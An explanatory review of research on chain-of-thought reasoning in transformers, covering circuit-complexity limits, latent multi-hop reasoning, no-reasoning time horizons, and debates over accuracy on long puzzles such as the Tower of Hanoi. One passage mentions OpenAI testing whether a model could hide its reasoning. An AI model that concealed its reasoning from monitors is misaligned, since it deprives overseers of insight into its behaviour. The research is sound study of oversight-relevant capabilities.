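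*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses one transformer for inputs of every length. The transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a head that moves along a long tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token recording the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved.

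The text doesn't contain the tape, so the model has to reconstruct the cell it needs. It adds up all the moves so far to find where the head is, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. This is awkward because attention computes averages instead of sums. At token 50, a head position of 10 appears as 10/50, and at token 80 the same position appears as 10/80. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also computing 1/50 or 1/80 and rescaling each pair of numbers to a standard length. The two pairs become identical, so the model can match them. This makes t tokens enough to simulate t steps of the machine.

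### From no written tokens to polynomially many

Merrill and Sabharwal work out what a transformer can compute for different rates at which the chain grows with the input length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Four cups |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems solvable in logarithmic space | No known problem for which this many tokens help |
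| Proportional to n | All regular languages, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages | Five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | What does a given circuit output? |

A problem can be solved in logarithmic space if a computer needs only enough working memory to track a few positions in the input. A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one read-through. For five cups, 120 states are enough. The context-sensitive languages are a much larger class, which contains every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with memory proportional to the input's length. A chain length proportional to n², which falls between the last two rows of the table, is enough to determine whether you can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets.

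Later work tightened the result for logarithmic chains, which, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, do not take a transformer out of TC0. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof based on trying every possible chain in parallel. If the model has only two possible tokens and writes 20 of them, there are about a million possible texts. A circuit can contain a separate copy of the model for each text, and each copy can check whether every token is the one the model would have written. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs that text's answer. Checking all tokens of all texts at the same time adds only two gates to the depth.

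For inputs of a million bits, a chain of log n tokens multiplies the circuit's size by about a million, so the size is still polynomial in n. A chain of n tokens would multiply it by 2 to the power of a million. The proof doesn't show how fast the chain must grow, between log n and n, before a transformer can start solving new problems.

These results are all about idealized transformers. The simulation of Turing machines assumes that attention spreads its weight evenly over the best-scoring positions and ignores the rest, which real models only approximate. It also assumes a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result by Jiang and colleagues in which transformers with standard attention can simulate any Turing machine, if the chain can be as long as the machine needs.

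Other assumptions can remove the benefit of a chain entirely, because a long chain only adds power if later steps can find and use what earlier steps wrote. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies the original two-part version of the transformer, with fixed precision and no position encodings. While it writes, such a model can detect whether something occurred earlier in its output, but not how often. The paper proves that if the model never stops, it eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs twice, and that formulas applied directly to the input can describe the complete output without token-by-token generation. A model like this couldn't follow the cups for long, because its answer depends only on how many times each token occurs in the input, up to some maximum, and not on the order of the tokens.

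### What doesn't depend on a conjecture

The results in the table are proved, but most of the differences between its rows are not. The five-cups problem separates the first row from the third only if TC0 and NC1 differ, and circuit evaluation separates the first from the last only if TC0 and P differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 and P differ as an open question in August 2026.

One advantage of long chains can be proved without any conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal show that an ordinary computer can reproduce a chain of n tokens in roughly n² steps, and that a chain of n³ tokens can simulate any Turing machine that runs for n³ steps. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in anything close to n². A transformer with a chain of n³ tokens can therefore solve problems that the same kind of transformer cannot solve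 with a chain of n tokens or with no chain. However, this advantage may have nothing to do with depth. One pass over n tokens involves about n² comparisons, which is too little computation to solve these problems.

One result for constant-precision transformers needs no unproven assumptions and depends less on total work. A transformer with a chain proportional to log n can't determine whether a long input contains an odd number of 1s, but one that writes n tokens can, by keeping a running tally. A constant-depth circuit can simulate a transformer that writes T tokens by trying every possible chain in parallel, which takes a circuit of size exponential in T. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that constant-depth circuits without majority gates need enormous size to solve this problem. So the T needed to solve it must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, though that power may be small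 for a transformer with many layers.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit on how well transformers with several layers can apply several functions in a row. For example, the input may contain a table of people and their home towns, another of towns and their nearest airports, and a third of airports and their operators, followed by a question about who operates the airport nearest to Maria's home town. A transformer with L layers can apply L functions in a row only if its width grows as a power of the input length. With one more layer, an exponentially smaller width is enough. They also give a task that becomes exponentially easier with a chain of thought. A chain could help with the tables because a model that writes down the town and then the airport has only one lookup to do at a time.

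The proof uses the fact that each position in a standard language model can draw only on earlier positions. In other transformers, called encoders, every position can draw on the whole text. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, proving comparable limits for encoders would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

Kolaitis and Sengupta cite 2025 work by Bavandpour and colleagues, who derive lower bounds on the chain length needed to solve a range of standard problems. The bounds apply to transformers with hard attention, where each position uses only the highest-scoring information.

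### Blank tokens add width

We can test whether depth matters apart from total work by comparing a chain of thought with padding. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 blank tokens after the question and makes the model answer immediately after them. The model does about as much work as if it had written 10,000 tokens of reasoning, but it processes the blanks in parallel, as it would a long document, so they add no depth.

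Padding can still help, because each blank gives the model another place to store and combine information. To check whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, a model with n³ blanks could assign one to each combination of three numbers, since there are fewer than n³ combinations. For five cups, blanks could hold the results of combining different swaps, but the model would still need more layers to combine those results further.

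The TC0 limit also applies to padded transformers if the number of blanks is polynomial in n, because the padded input still has polynomial length and a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce the forward pass. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that, in a standard idealized model, polynomial padding is enough to solve every problem in TC0. A chain of thought of polynomial length extends this to P. Nobody has proved that TC0 and P differ, so it is still a conjecture that a chain can do things that no polynomial amount of padding can.

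Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why models in an early experiment did no better when they wrote a row of dots before answering than when they answered directly.

If that conjecture holds, long chains differ from short ones in the strictest sense, because they can solve problems that short chains cannot. But "long" and "short" here describe how the chain's length grows with the size of the problem. Following 100 swaps takes about 100 written arrangements, and following 10,000 takes about 10,000. The theorems don't identify a length, such as 10,000 tokens, at which a given model changes. They also don't predict new behaviour, since they are only about which answers a suitably built network can reach.

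### Training small transformers on the four tasks

Li and colleagues tested their theory by training small transformers on four tasks. In modular addition, the model adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 2 or 7. The other tasks are combining shuffles of five items, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a prime, and computing the output of a random circuit. Only modular addition is known to have a general constant-depth method.

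Li and colleagues trained models in three ways. Some learned only from final answers. Others wrote out a chain of intermediate results before answering. A third group, trained with "hints", also learned from the correct intermediate results, but had to produce them in parallel, at positions in the input, without reading back the earlier ones. Hints also give the model information about the method during training, so they control for the possibility that a chain helps only by providing that information.

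The researchers varied the number of layers and the length of the problems, and trained each model for up to a million steps with 64 new examples per step. The addition results matched the theory. One layer was enough to tell odd from even, and with hints, shallow models could add modulo 7 at moderate lengths, though chains worked much better on long inputs. For shuffles, accuracy without a chain mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five items. With a chain, models solved the task once they had more than a few layers. Chains also beat hints on squaring and circuits, with the largest gains in the shallowest models.

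Li and colleagues gave the model the correct chain up to each point and counted an example as solved only if the model predicted the next token correctly every time. A model that made a mistake in the chain but still reached the right answer would have got no credit.

The failures of models without chains are weaker evidence, because a model may fail to learn something it could in principle compute. For example, these models had trouble learning the squaring task, even though a shallow circuit could do it. All the primes were below 1,000, so the remainders must start to repeat within 1,000 squarings. The circuit could count the squarings, work out their place in the cycle and look up the answer in a large table. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the task doesn't meet the technical conditions under which cryptographers believe repeated squaring has no shortcut.

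### Can training find such chains?

The theorems about chains show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this. It proves that gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors, can teach a one-layer transformer to solve an NC1-complete problem with a chain of thought. Earlier proofs of this type covered tasks such as telling odd from even, which a transformer can do without a chain.

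The training problems are lists of equations that depend on one another. A simple list might be b = +a, c = −b, a = −1, and the model works out the value of each variable in turn. In harder versions, shuffles replace the plus and minus signs, so the model has to do much the same as someone keeping track of cups as they are shuffled.

Huang and colleagues also find that whether a model trained on short lists can handle longer ones depends on what it has to track. If it tracks the order of all five cups, exactly one shuffle leads from any given order to any other. Training on lists of a fixed length is then enough for the model to handle lists of length d raised to some power between 0 and 1, where d is the longest length the analysis allows. If the power were one half and d were 10,000, for instance, the model could handle lists of 100 shuffles. If the model tracks only a ball under one of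 the cups, many shuffles have the same effect, and 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move the ball from position 2 to position 4. The model can then handle lists at most a constant factor longer than those it trained on.

The reason is how well attention can find the latest state and the next action, which the model needs for each step, as the text grows longer. When many actions have the same effect, some attention goes to irrelevant entries, and on long lists this adds up. In the experiments, models trained on a cycle of six states remained almost perfectly accurate on much longer lists, while models trained on shuffles of five items soon failed.

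The second group could extend its range by training on its own output. At each stage, the model solves problems twice as long as those it last trained on, then trains on the chains of thought it produced. Huang and colleagues prove that the solvable length doubles each time, so ten stages multiply it by about a thousand. After several stages in their experiments, the models that tracked shuffles did as well as those that tracked the cycle.

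The initial training used chains in which every intermediate result was correct. Developers of reasoning models often reward a model for a correct final answer and leave it to find useful steps itself, which is a harder learning problem. The theorem also covers only a single layer and an artificial task in which the right next step is always clear.

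## How much can a model do without writing any steps?

Researchers measure what a trained model can do in one forward pass by switching off its reasoning and making it answer immediately. A long answer such as 27,048,196 still takes several tokens, so the model may get a few forward passes instead of one, but it can't write any intermediate steps.

### Questions with a missing link

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers call this a two-hop question because it combines two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The word "Texas" isn't in the question or the answer.

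The right answer doesn't show that the model used both facts. Dallas and Austin occur together in many texts, so the model might have learned a direct association between them, or it might have guessed. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" just because the actress's name often appears near it. Yang and colleagues therefore drop every question whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

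Invented facts give a cleaner test because no model could have memorised the combined answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was real. This shows that a model can chain two facts without writing anything down, but that having learned both is not enough.

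### Tracing the route from Dallas to Austin

Researchers can also look inside the network. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or state capitals, and the researchers could map which features influence which others.

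For the Dallas question, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Together with features for "capital", these promote the output "Austin".

The map describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing the activity of the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. In another test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the question still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer.

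They also found such a direct link, working alongside the two-step route. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their results are good evidence that a model can reason in two internal steps, but don't show how often it does.

The second step can fail even when the first succeeds. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), several studies found that models often retrieve the intermediate item correctly but don't use it in later layers. One possible reason is that the model retrieves the item too late. If it works out "Texas" at layer 50, but only earlier layers can supply the capital of Texas, it can't retrieve the capital until it writes "Texas" and starts another pass. This explanation may be too simple, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether successive hops correspond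 to successive layers at all.

### How many hops?

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly accuracy falls as the chain of facts gets longer. They built questions of up to six hops from real facts in Wikidata, a public database. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They removed any chain in which two non-neighbouring items were directly linked, and counted a question only if the model could answer each of its hops separately.

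With reasoning off, the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory. None of them got more than 12% right on questions with four or more hops.

The models did far better when the prompt contained the facts, even though the researchers had replaced real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models were right every time at two hops and at least 94% of the time at three. Kimi's accuracy then fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. Attention can fetch a fact from the prompt at any layer, which could explain the advantage over memory if a model can recall memorised facts only at certain layers.

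Some hops are harder than others, however. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two connections away from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. This question is harder than following a chain of facts because the model has to consider several neighbours and rule out points that are also directly connected to the start. At three connections the models scored 12% to 24%. Random guessing would do about as well, because roughly a quarter of the points are that far from the start. Twelve other models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

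### Arithmetic at a glance

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic without reasoning. Their main subject was whether meaningless filler tokens help, but they also measured accuracy without filler. One task, modelled on a 2025 test by Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, had five to seven nested operations. The other was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The models saw ten solved examples before each problem. These are the results for eight of them:

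| Model | Nested operations | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 99.3% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 42.2% |

Every model except GPT-5.5 did better at multiplication, often by a wide margin. This fits the difference in depth between the tasks. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 single-digit products that don't depend on one another, and then an addition. In an expression such as ((8 + 5) × 3 − 4) × 2, each operation after the first needs the result of the one before it.

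The individual scores are uncertain, partly because Baherwani and colleagues reached the models through outside providers whose settings they couldn't control. They warn against reading the results as a ranking. When they ran Qwen3.5 locally, it scored close to zero on nested operations and 90.6% on multiplication. The researchers also couldn't write the start of the answer for the GPT models and Opus 4.6, a technique they used elsewhere to prevent visible working. Even so, many models clearly can't do nested arithmetic with up to seven operations without written steps, while GPT-5.5 can do it almost perfectly.

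### Learned shortcuts

A model can do without written steps either by carrying them out in successive layers or by finding a method that needs fewer steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, a 2022 paper by Bingbin Liu and colleagues, showed that small transformers often learn the second kind of solution. The team studied automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton with 120 states, for example, can track five cups. With ordinary training on examples, the transformers learned solutions that use far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps.

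These shortcuts turned out to be brittle when inputs differed from the training data. To decide whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, for example, a network can count all the 1s at once and then convert the total to "odd" or "even". If its training lists never contained more than 60 1s, it may convert a total of 70 incorrectly. A network that goes through the list one item at a time only has to switch between "odd" and "even" at each 1, however long the list is.

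Developers can also train a model to stop writing out its steps. Baherwani and colleagues summarise two papers on this by Yuntian Deng and others. In the first, from 2023, the researchers used a model that writes out its working to train another to do the reasoning across its layers. In the second, from 2024, they trained a model on problems with written solutions and gradually removed the working. By the end, the model wrote only answers and solved more than half of GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

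With enough training, the model could therefore do without writing many of the steps in those solutions. But school problems take only a few steps, which a network with dozens of layers can do internally. Problems with no shallow method would still, as they got larger, need more sequential steps than the network's layers could perform.

### Half an hour of mathematics

To compare tasks of different kinds, researchers use a model's time horizon, which is how long people take over problems that the model solves half the time. They estimate it by timing people on each problem and fitting a curve to the model's success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on competition mathematics without a chain of thought, AISI measured a horizon of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

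That increase was far faster than forecasters had expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" means chain of thought) followed an earlier forecast by the same team, which used data up to April 2026 to predict horizons of over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Those predictions imply a doubling roughly every 12 to 17 months, but Astra's horizon was more than eight times Sol's. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training. Astra is also a looped model, so its result doesn't show what a standard transformer can do.

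In September 2026 the forecasters tested Astra on their own broader collection of 37 benchmarks. They instructed it to give the answer as its first token and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and it failed so few tasks that the horizon was hard to calculate. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The forecasters thought this implausible and added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, assuming that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied gave an estimate of 9 minutes.

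They settled on 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. When a commenter asked for evidence of the assumed failures, the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some puzzles that take people much less time, and that a few benchmarks of very long tasks would be enough to lower the estimate substantially. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the agreement with AISI's figure depend partly on data that nobody has collected.

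Astra's results varied widely by task, which the combined figure doesn't show. It solved every problem that required up to ten lookups in a row and 77% of the competition mathematics problems, but only 31% of the Sudokus and 15% of the KenKens, which are arithmetic puzzles on a grid. Its horizon for KenKen was about 15 seconds.

Human working time is thus a poor guide to what a model can do without writing any steps. People may take a long time on a task because they read slowly or have to recall many facts, even if few of the steps depend on one another. Ten lookups could take as few as four rounds if the model doubles its jumps, as with the numbered boxes, but in a grid puzzle many entries can depend on others that the solver hasn't yet worked out. The horizon is also much shorter if we require the model to be reliable. With the imaginary benchmarks included, Astra's horizon for an 80%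 success rate on short-answer tasks is about a minute and a half.

### The same model with reasoning on

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 at different effort settings. The tasks included deciding which of two symbols was more common in a list and whether a route existed between two points in a network. With reasoning off, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. At low, medium and high effort it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

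The failure at counting symbols is surprising, because a transformer can in theory count them in a single pass, however long the list. So limited depth can't be the only reason GPT-5.2 needed a chain of thought. The model also hadn't learned to do everything that is possible in a single pass, and better training could fix this without changing the architecture.

Astra still needs written reasoning for much of its mathematics. To test whether Astra could hide its reasoning, OpenAI wanted problems that the model couldn't solve without a chain of thought, so it chose ones that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens.

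### Is the gap closing?

On any fixed set of short tasks, the gap between answering immediately and reasoning at length is closing. A model that reasons can't score above 100%, so once it has mastered a test, only the score without reasoning can improve. GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the nested arithmetic problems without reasoning, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them. AISI's mathematics results suggest the same trend.

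The improvement is uneven, though. In October 2026, the open models in Detkov and colleagues' study still failed nearly all four-hop questions from memory, and even the largest had trouble finding a point two connections away. Making models bigger has evidently not been enough alone to solve either problem.

The gap is probably widening among the hardest problems that AI systems can solve. In the same autumn that Astra reached a horizon of about half an hour without reasoning, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. No published measurement puts the two abilities on the same scale, so it is unclear which is growing faster in proportion. But the rise from 4 minutes to 31 added less than half an hour to what a model can do without reasoning, which is a small part of the time that people had spent on those problems.

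## Does accuracy keep rising as the chain gets longer?

Accuracy could rise steadily as a chain gets longer, jump at some length, or peak and then fall. To find out which happens, researchers need to change only the chain's length, but none of their methods quite does this.

### How researchers vary the length

An effort setting changes the typical length of a model's reasoning, but the model still writes more for some questions than for others. A token limit controls the length more tightly, but it may cut the model off before it reaches an answer.

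Researchers can also make a model continue after it would have stopped. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues did this in 2025 with s1, a model they trained on only 1,000 worked solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes their technique, budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning short or extends it. To extend it, the software removes the marker that ends the reasoning and inserts the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, this raised s1's score from 50% to 57%, or two more questions out of 30. The score levelled off after about six insertions.

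Training can lengthen chains too. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and its AIME score rose from 16% to 71%. But the training also changed what the model wrote, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the extra length.

### Harder questions draw longer chains

Comparing the accuracy of a model's long and short answers is a misleading way to test whether longer chains help, because models write more when a question is hard. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right in about 1,000 tokens each, and 50% of hard ones in about 10,000. Long chains would then look harmful, even if cutting them to 1,000 tokens would reduce the score on the hard questions to 10%.

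In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river, with rules about who may be left with whom. The model used the most tokens on the versions it failed most often, which had four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. With a boat that holds four, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and used fewer tokens.

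Asking the same question many times doesn't remove the problem, because a run that finds the answer early can stop, while one that has gone wrong may continue until it reaches the limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a puzzle, it often settled on a wrong answer early and wasted the rest of its tokens. A fair comparison has to use the same questions and change the effort setting or the limit.

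### From o1 to GPT-6 Astra

The best-known curve of this kind is for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on AIME questions against the computation it used to answer them. Accuracy rises smoothly along a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, wrote in *OpenAI o1 Results* that accuracy rises linearly as computation grows exponentially. OpenAI gave no figures for the computation, so we can't tell how much accuracy each doubling added.

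Average accuracy can rise smoothly like this even if every problem has a sharp threshold, a chain length below which the model fails and above which it succeeds. If equal numbers of problems need 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, 2,000 to 4,000, and 4,000 to 8,000, each doubling adds the same number of solved problems, so the average rises with the logarithm of length.

More detailed figures exist for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, and *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the model's score on that index at the highest effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a set of games whose rules the model has to work out by playing.

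| Effort | Intelligence Index | Minutes per index task | ARC-AGI-3, keeping only notes | ARC-AGI-3, keeping reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | Not given | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Artificial Analysis gives token counts for two of the index scores. Astra scored 45 with reasoning off, using 12 million tokens over the whole index, and 57 at maximum effort, using 54.3 million. The 12-point gain took about 2.2 doublings in tokens, or one doubling for every 5.5 points. If scores continued to rise logarithmically at that rate, each further 5.5 points would require twice as many tokens. A score of 62.5 would take 109 million tokens, 68 would take 217 million, and 79 would take nearly 870 million.

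Even that is optimistic, because the score rises more slowly as the time per task grows. From low to medium effort, the time slightly more than doubles and the score rises by 9 points. From extra high to maximum effort, the time also doubles, but the score rises by only 2 points.

Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort, both on the index and in the games when it kept only its notes. This may be because a model can still work through a problem in its visible answer when reasoning is set to "none". If tokens are roughly proportional to time, Astra wrote about 9 million at low effort, fewer than the 12 million it wrote with reasoning off. A higher effort setting may therefore not always mean a longer chain.

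In the games, being able to continue its earlier reasoning also made far more difference to Astra's score than reasoning longer before each move. In the standard test, Astra carried forward only the notes it selected. When ARC Prize used software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. Maximum effort also cost less than no reasoning in the standard test, at $26,098 a run compared with $49,791, perhaps because better moves finish a game sooner.

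### Tests with a known number of steps

An effort setting gives a model more steps for the same questions. Some tests instead use questions that need more steps, and accuracy usually falls on those. That is compatible with accuracy rising when a model takes more steps on the same questions.

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, varied the number of required steps from 5 to 50 in three tasks. In one, the model had to follow the rotations and shifts of a 3 × 3 grid of numbers. In another, it updated seven variables. The third task had ten agents who formed alliances and rivalries, and each new relationship could imply others, somewhat like "the friend of my friend is my friend". Five models attempted each task 40 times at each length. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest overall:

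| Steps | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 98% | 35% |
| 10 | 25% | 90% | 5% |
| 25 | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| 50 | 10% | 55% | 5% |

With 40 attempts, each figure could easily be off by 12 points or more. Still, accuracy clearly falls, gradually for the variables and much faster for the alliances. The alliance scores also overstate how well Claude reasoned, since 56% of its correct answers followed working that contained a mistake.

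Chapra and colleagues suspect that the alliance task exposes a limit of the transformer architecture. To test whether more writing would help, they told Claude to restate all the agents' beliefs after each of 15 updates. It failed all 20 problems, as it had without the instruction. But its answers grew only from about 1,282 tokens to 1,362, so the experiment barely tested a longer chain. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a full restatement after every update would cover 675 relationships. Claude wrote about two tokens for each. Giving each agent a labelled position in the prompt raised the score from zero to 20%, so the limit isn't completely fixed.

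Chapra and colleagues had no access to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or DeepSeek-R1. They say that testing such models would be the most informative next experiment, and that good results on the alliance task would substantially weaken their explanation.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had already tested reasoning models this way on four puzzles, the best known being the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the shortest solution. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

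"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models with and without reasoning, such as two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 25 samples for each puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on moderately hard puzzles, but all the models scored close to zero on the hardest ones. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude with reasoning almost always succeeded with five disks and almost always failed with eight.

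The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got harder, but then used fewer near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though harder puzzles needed longer chains and the models were usually well below their token limit. Giving them an explicit method didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face a fundamental limit on what they can gain from longer chains.

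Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments mostly measured how much text the models could print. Printing one move takes about ten tokens, so the answer alone for 13 disks requires more than 80,000 tokens. *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, a blog post about the dispute, quotes someone who reran the test and calculated that none of the models could have printed a solution for more than 13 disks. Above about seven disks, Claude stated the method and began printing the answer without first working through the moves.

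But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, far below any of the limits. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limits and attributes it to models cutting their answers short. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models were making mistakes long before they ran out of space. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40.

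When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. This is good evidence that they knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out, because a computer running the program would execute the 32,767 moves.

His objection to the river-crossing puzzle was more damaging. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple had counted every failure on these cases against the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, but noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Gemini 2.5 Pro later succeeded with 100 pairs and a larger boat, which shows that the number of moves was not the main difficulty.

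The failures on the Tower of Hanoi were harder to dismiss. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini solve the puzzle in stages, asking for a few moves at a time and supplying the current position, so that output limits no longer mattered. Gemini still struggled once the puzzle had about eight disks.

Newer models have done better, though not uniformly. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and was the only model to solve logical satisfiability problems up to level six, but it solved Sudoku only at the easiest level. These models date from late 2025, before GPT-6.

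A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes more than a million moves, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a solution without a mistake. The system, MAKER, splits the task into single moves and has several model calls vote on each, so the solution is not one long chain of reasoning.

### Slope or cliff?

Shojaee and colleagues describe a gradual decline in accuracy followed by a collapse, and Utsho and colleagues compare the fall to a phase transition, such as water freezing. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, 2025) reports that accuracy collapses exponentially beyond a depth specific to each model. Whether these drops are thresholds depends partly on how researchers measure them.

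In the Tower of Hanoi, one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the size of the puzzle, would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. Plotted against the number of disks, its accuracy looks like it collapses, although the model is no worse at making each move. Much of the apparent collapse comes from marking answers as all or nothing, and from using an axis on which each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

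Utsho and colleagues define the collapse point as the difficulty level at which accuracy falls fastest. Any curve that falls unevenly has such a point, even if it falls gently, so finding one isn't evidence that accuracy collapses suddenly. Their difficulty levels also have no natural spacing, so a sharp fall between levels three and four may only mean that level four is much harder.

However, all-or-nothing marking doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. If Claude solved 97% of puzzles with five disks, and its errors were independent and equally likely at every move, it should have solved about 78% of puzzles with eight. It solved almost none, so something must make errors more likely as the puzzle grows.

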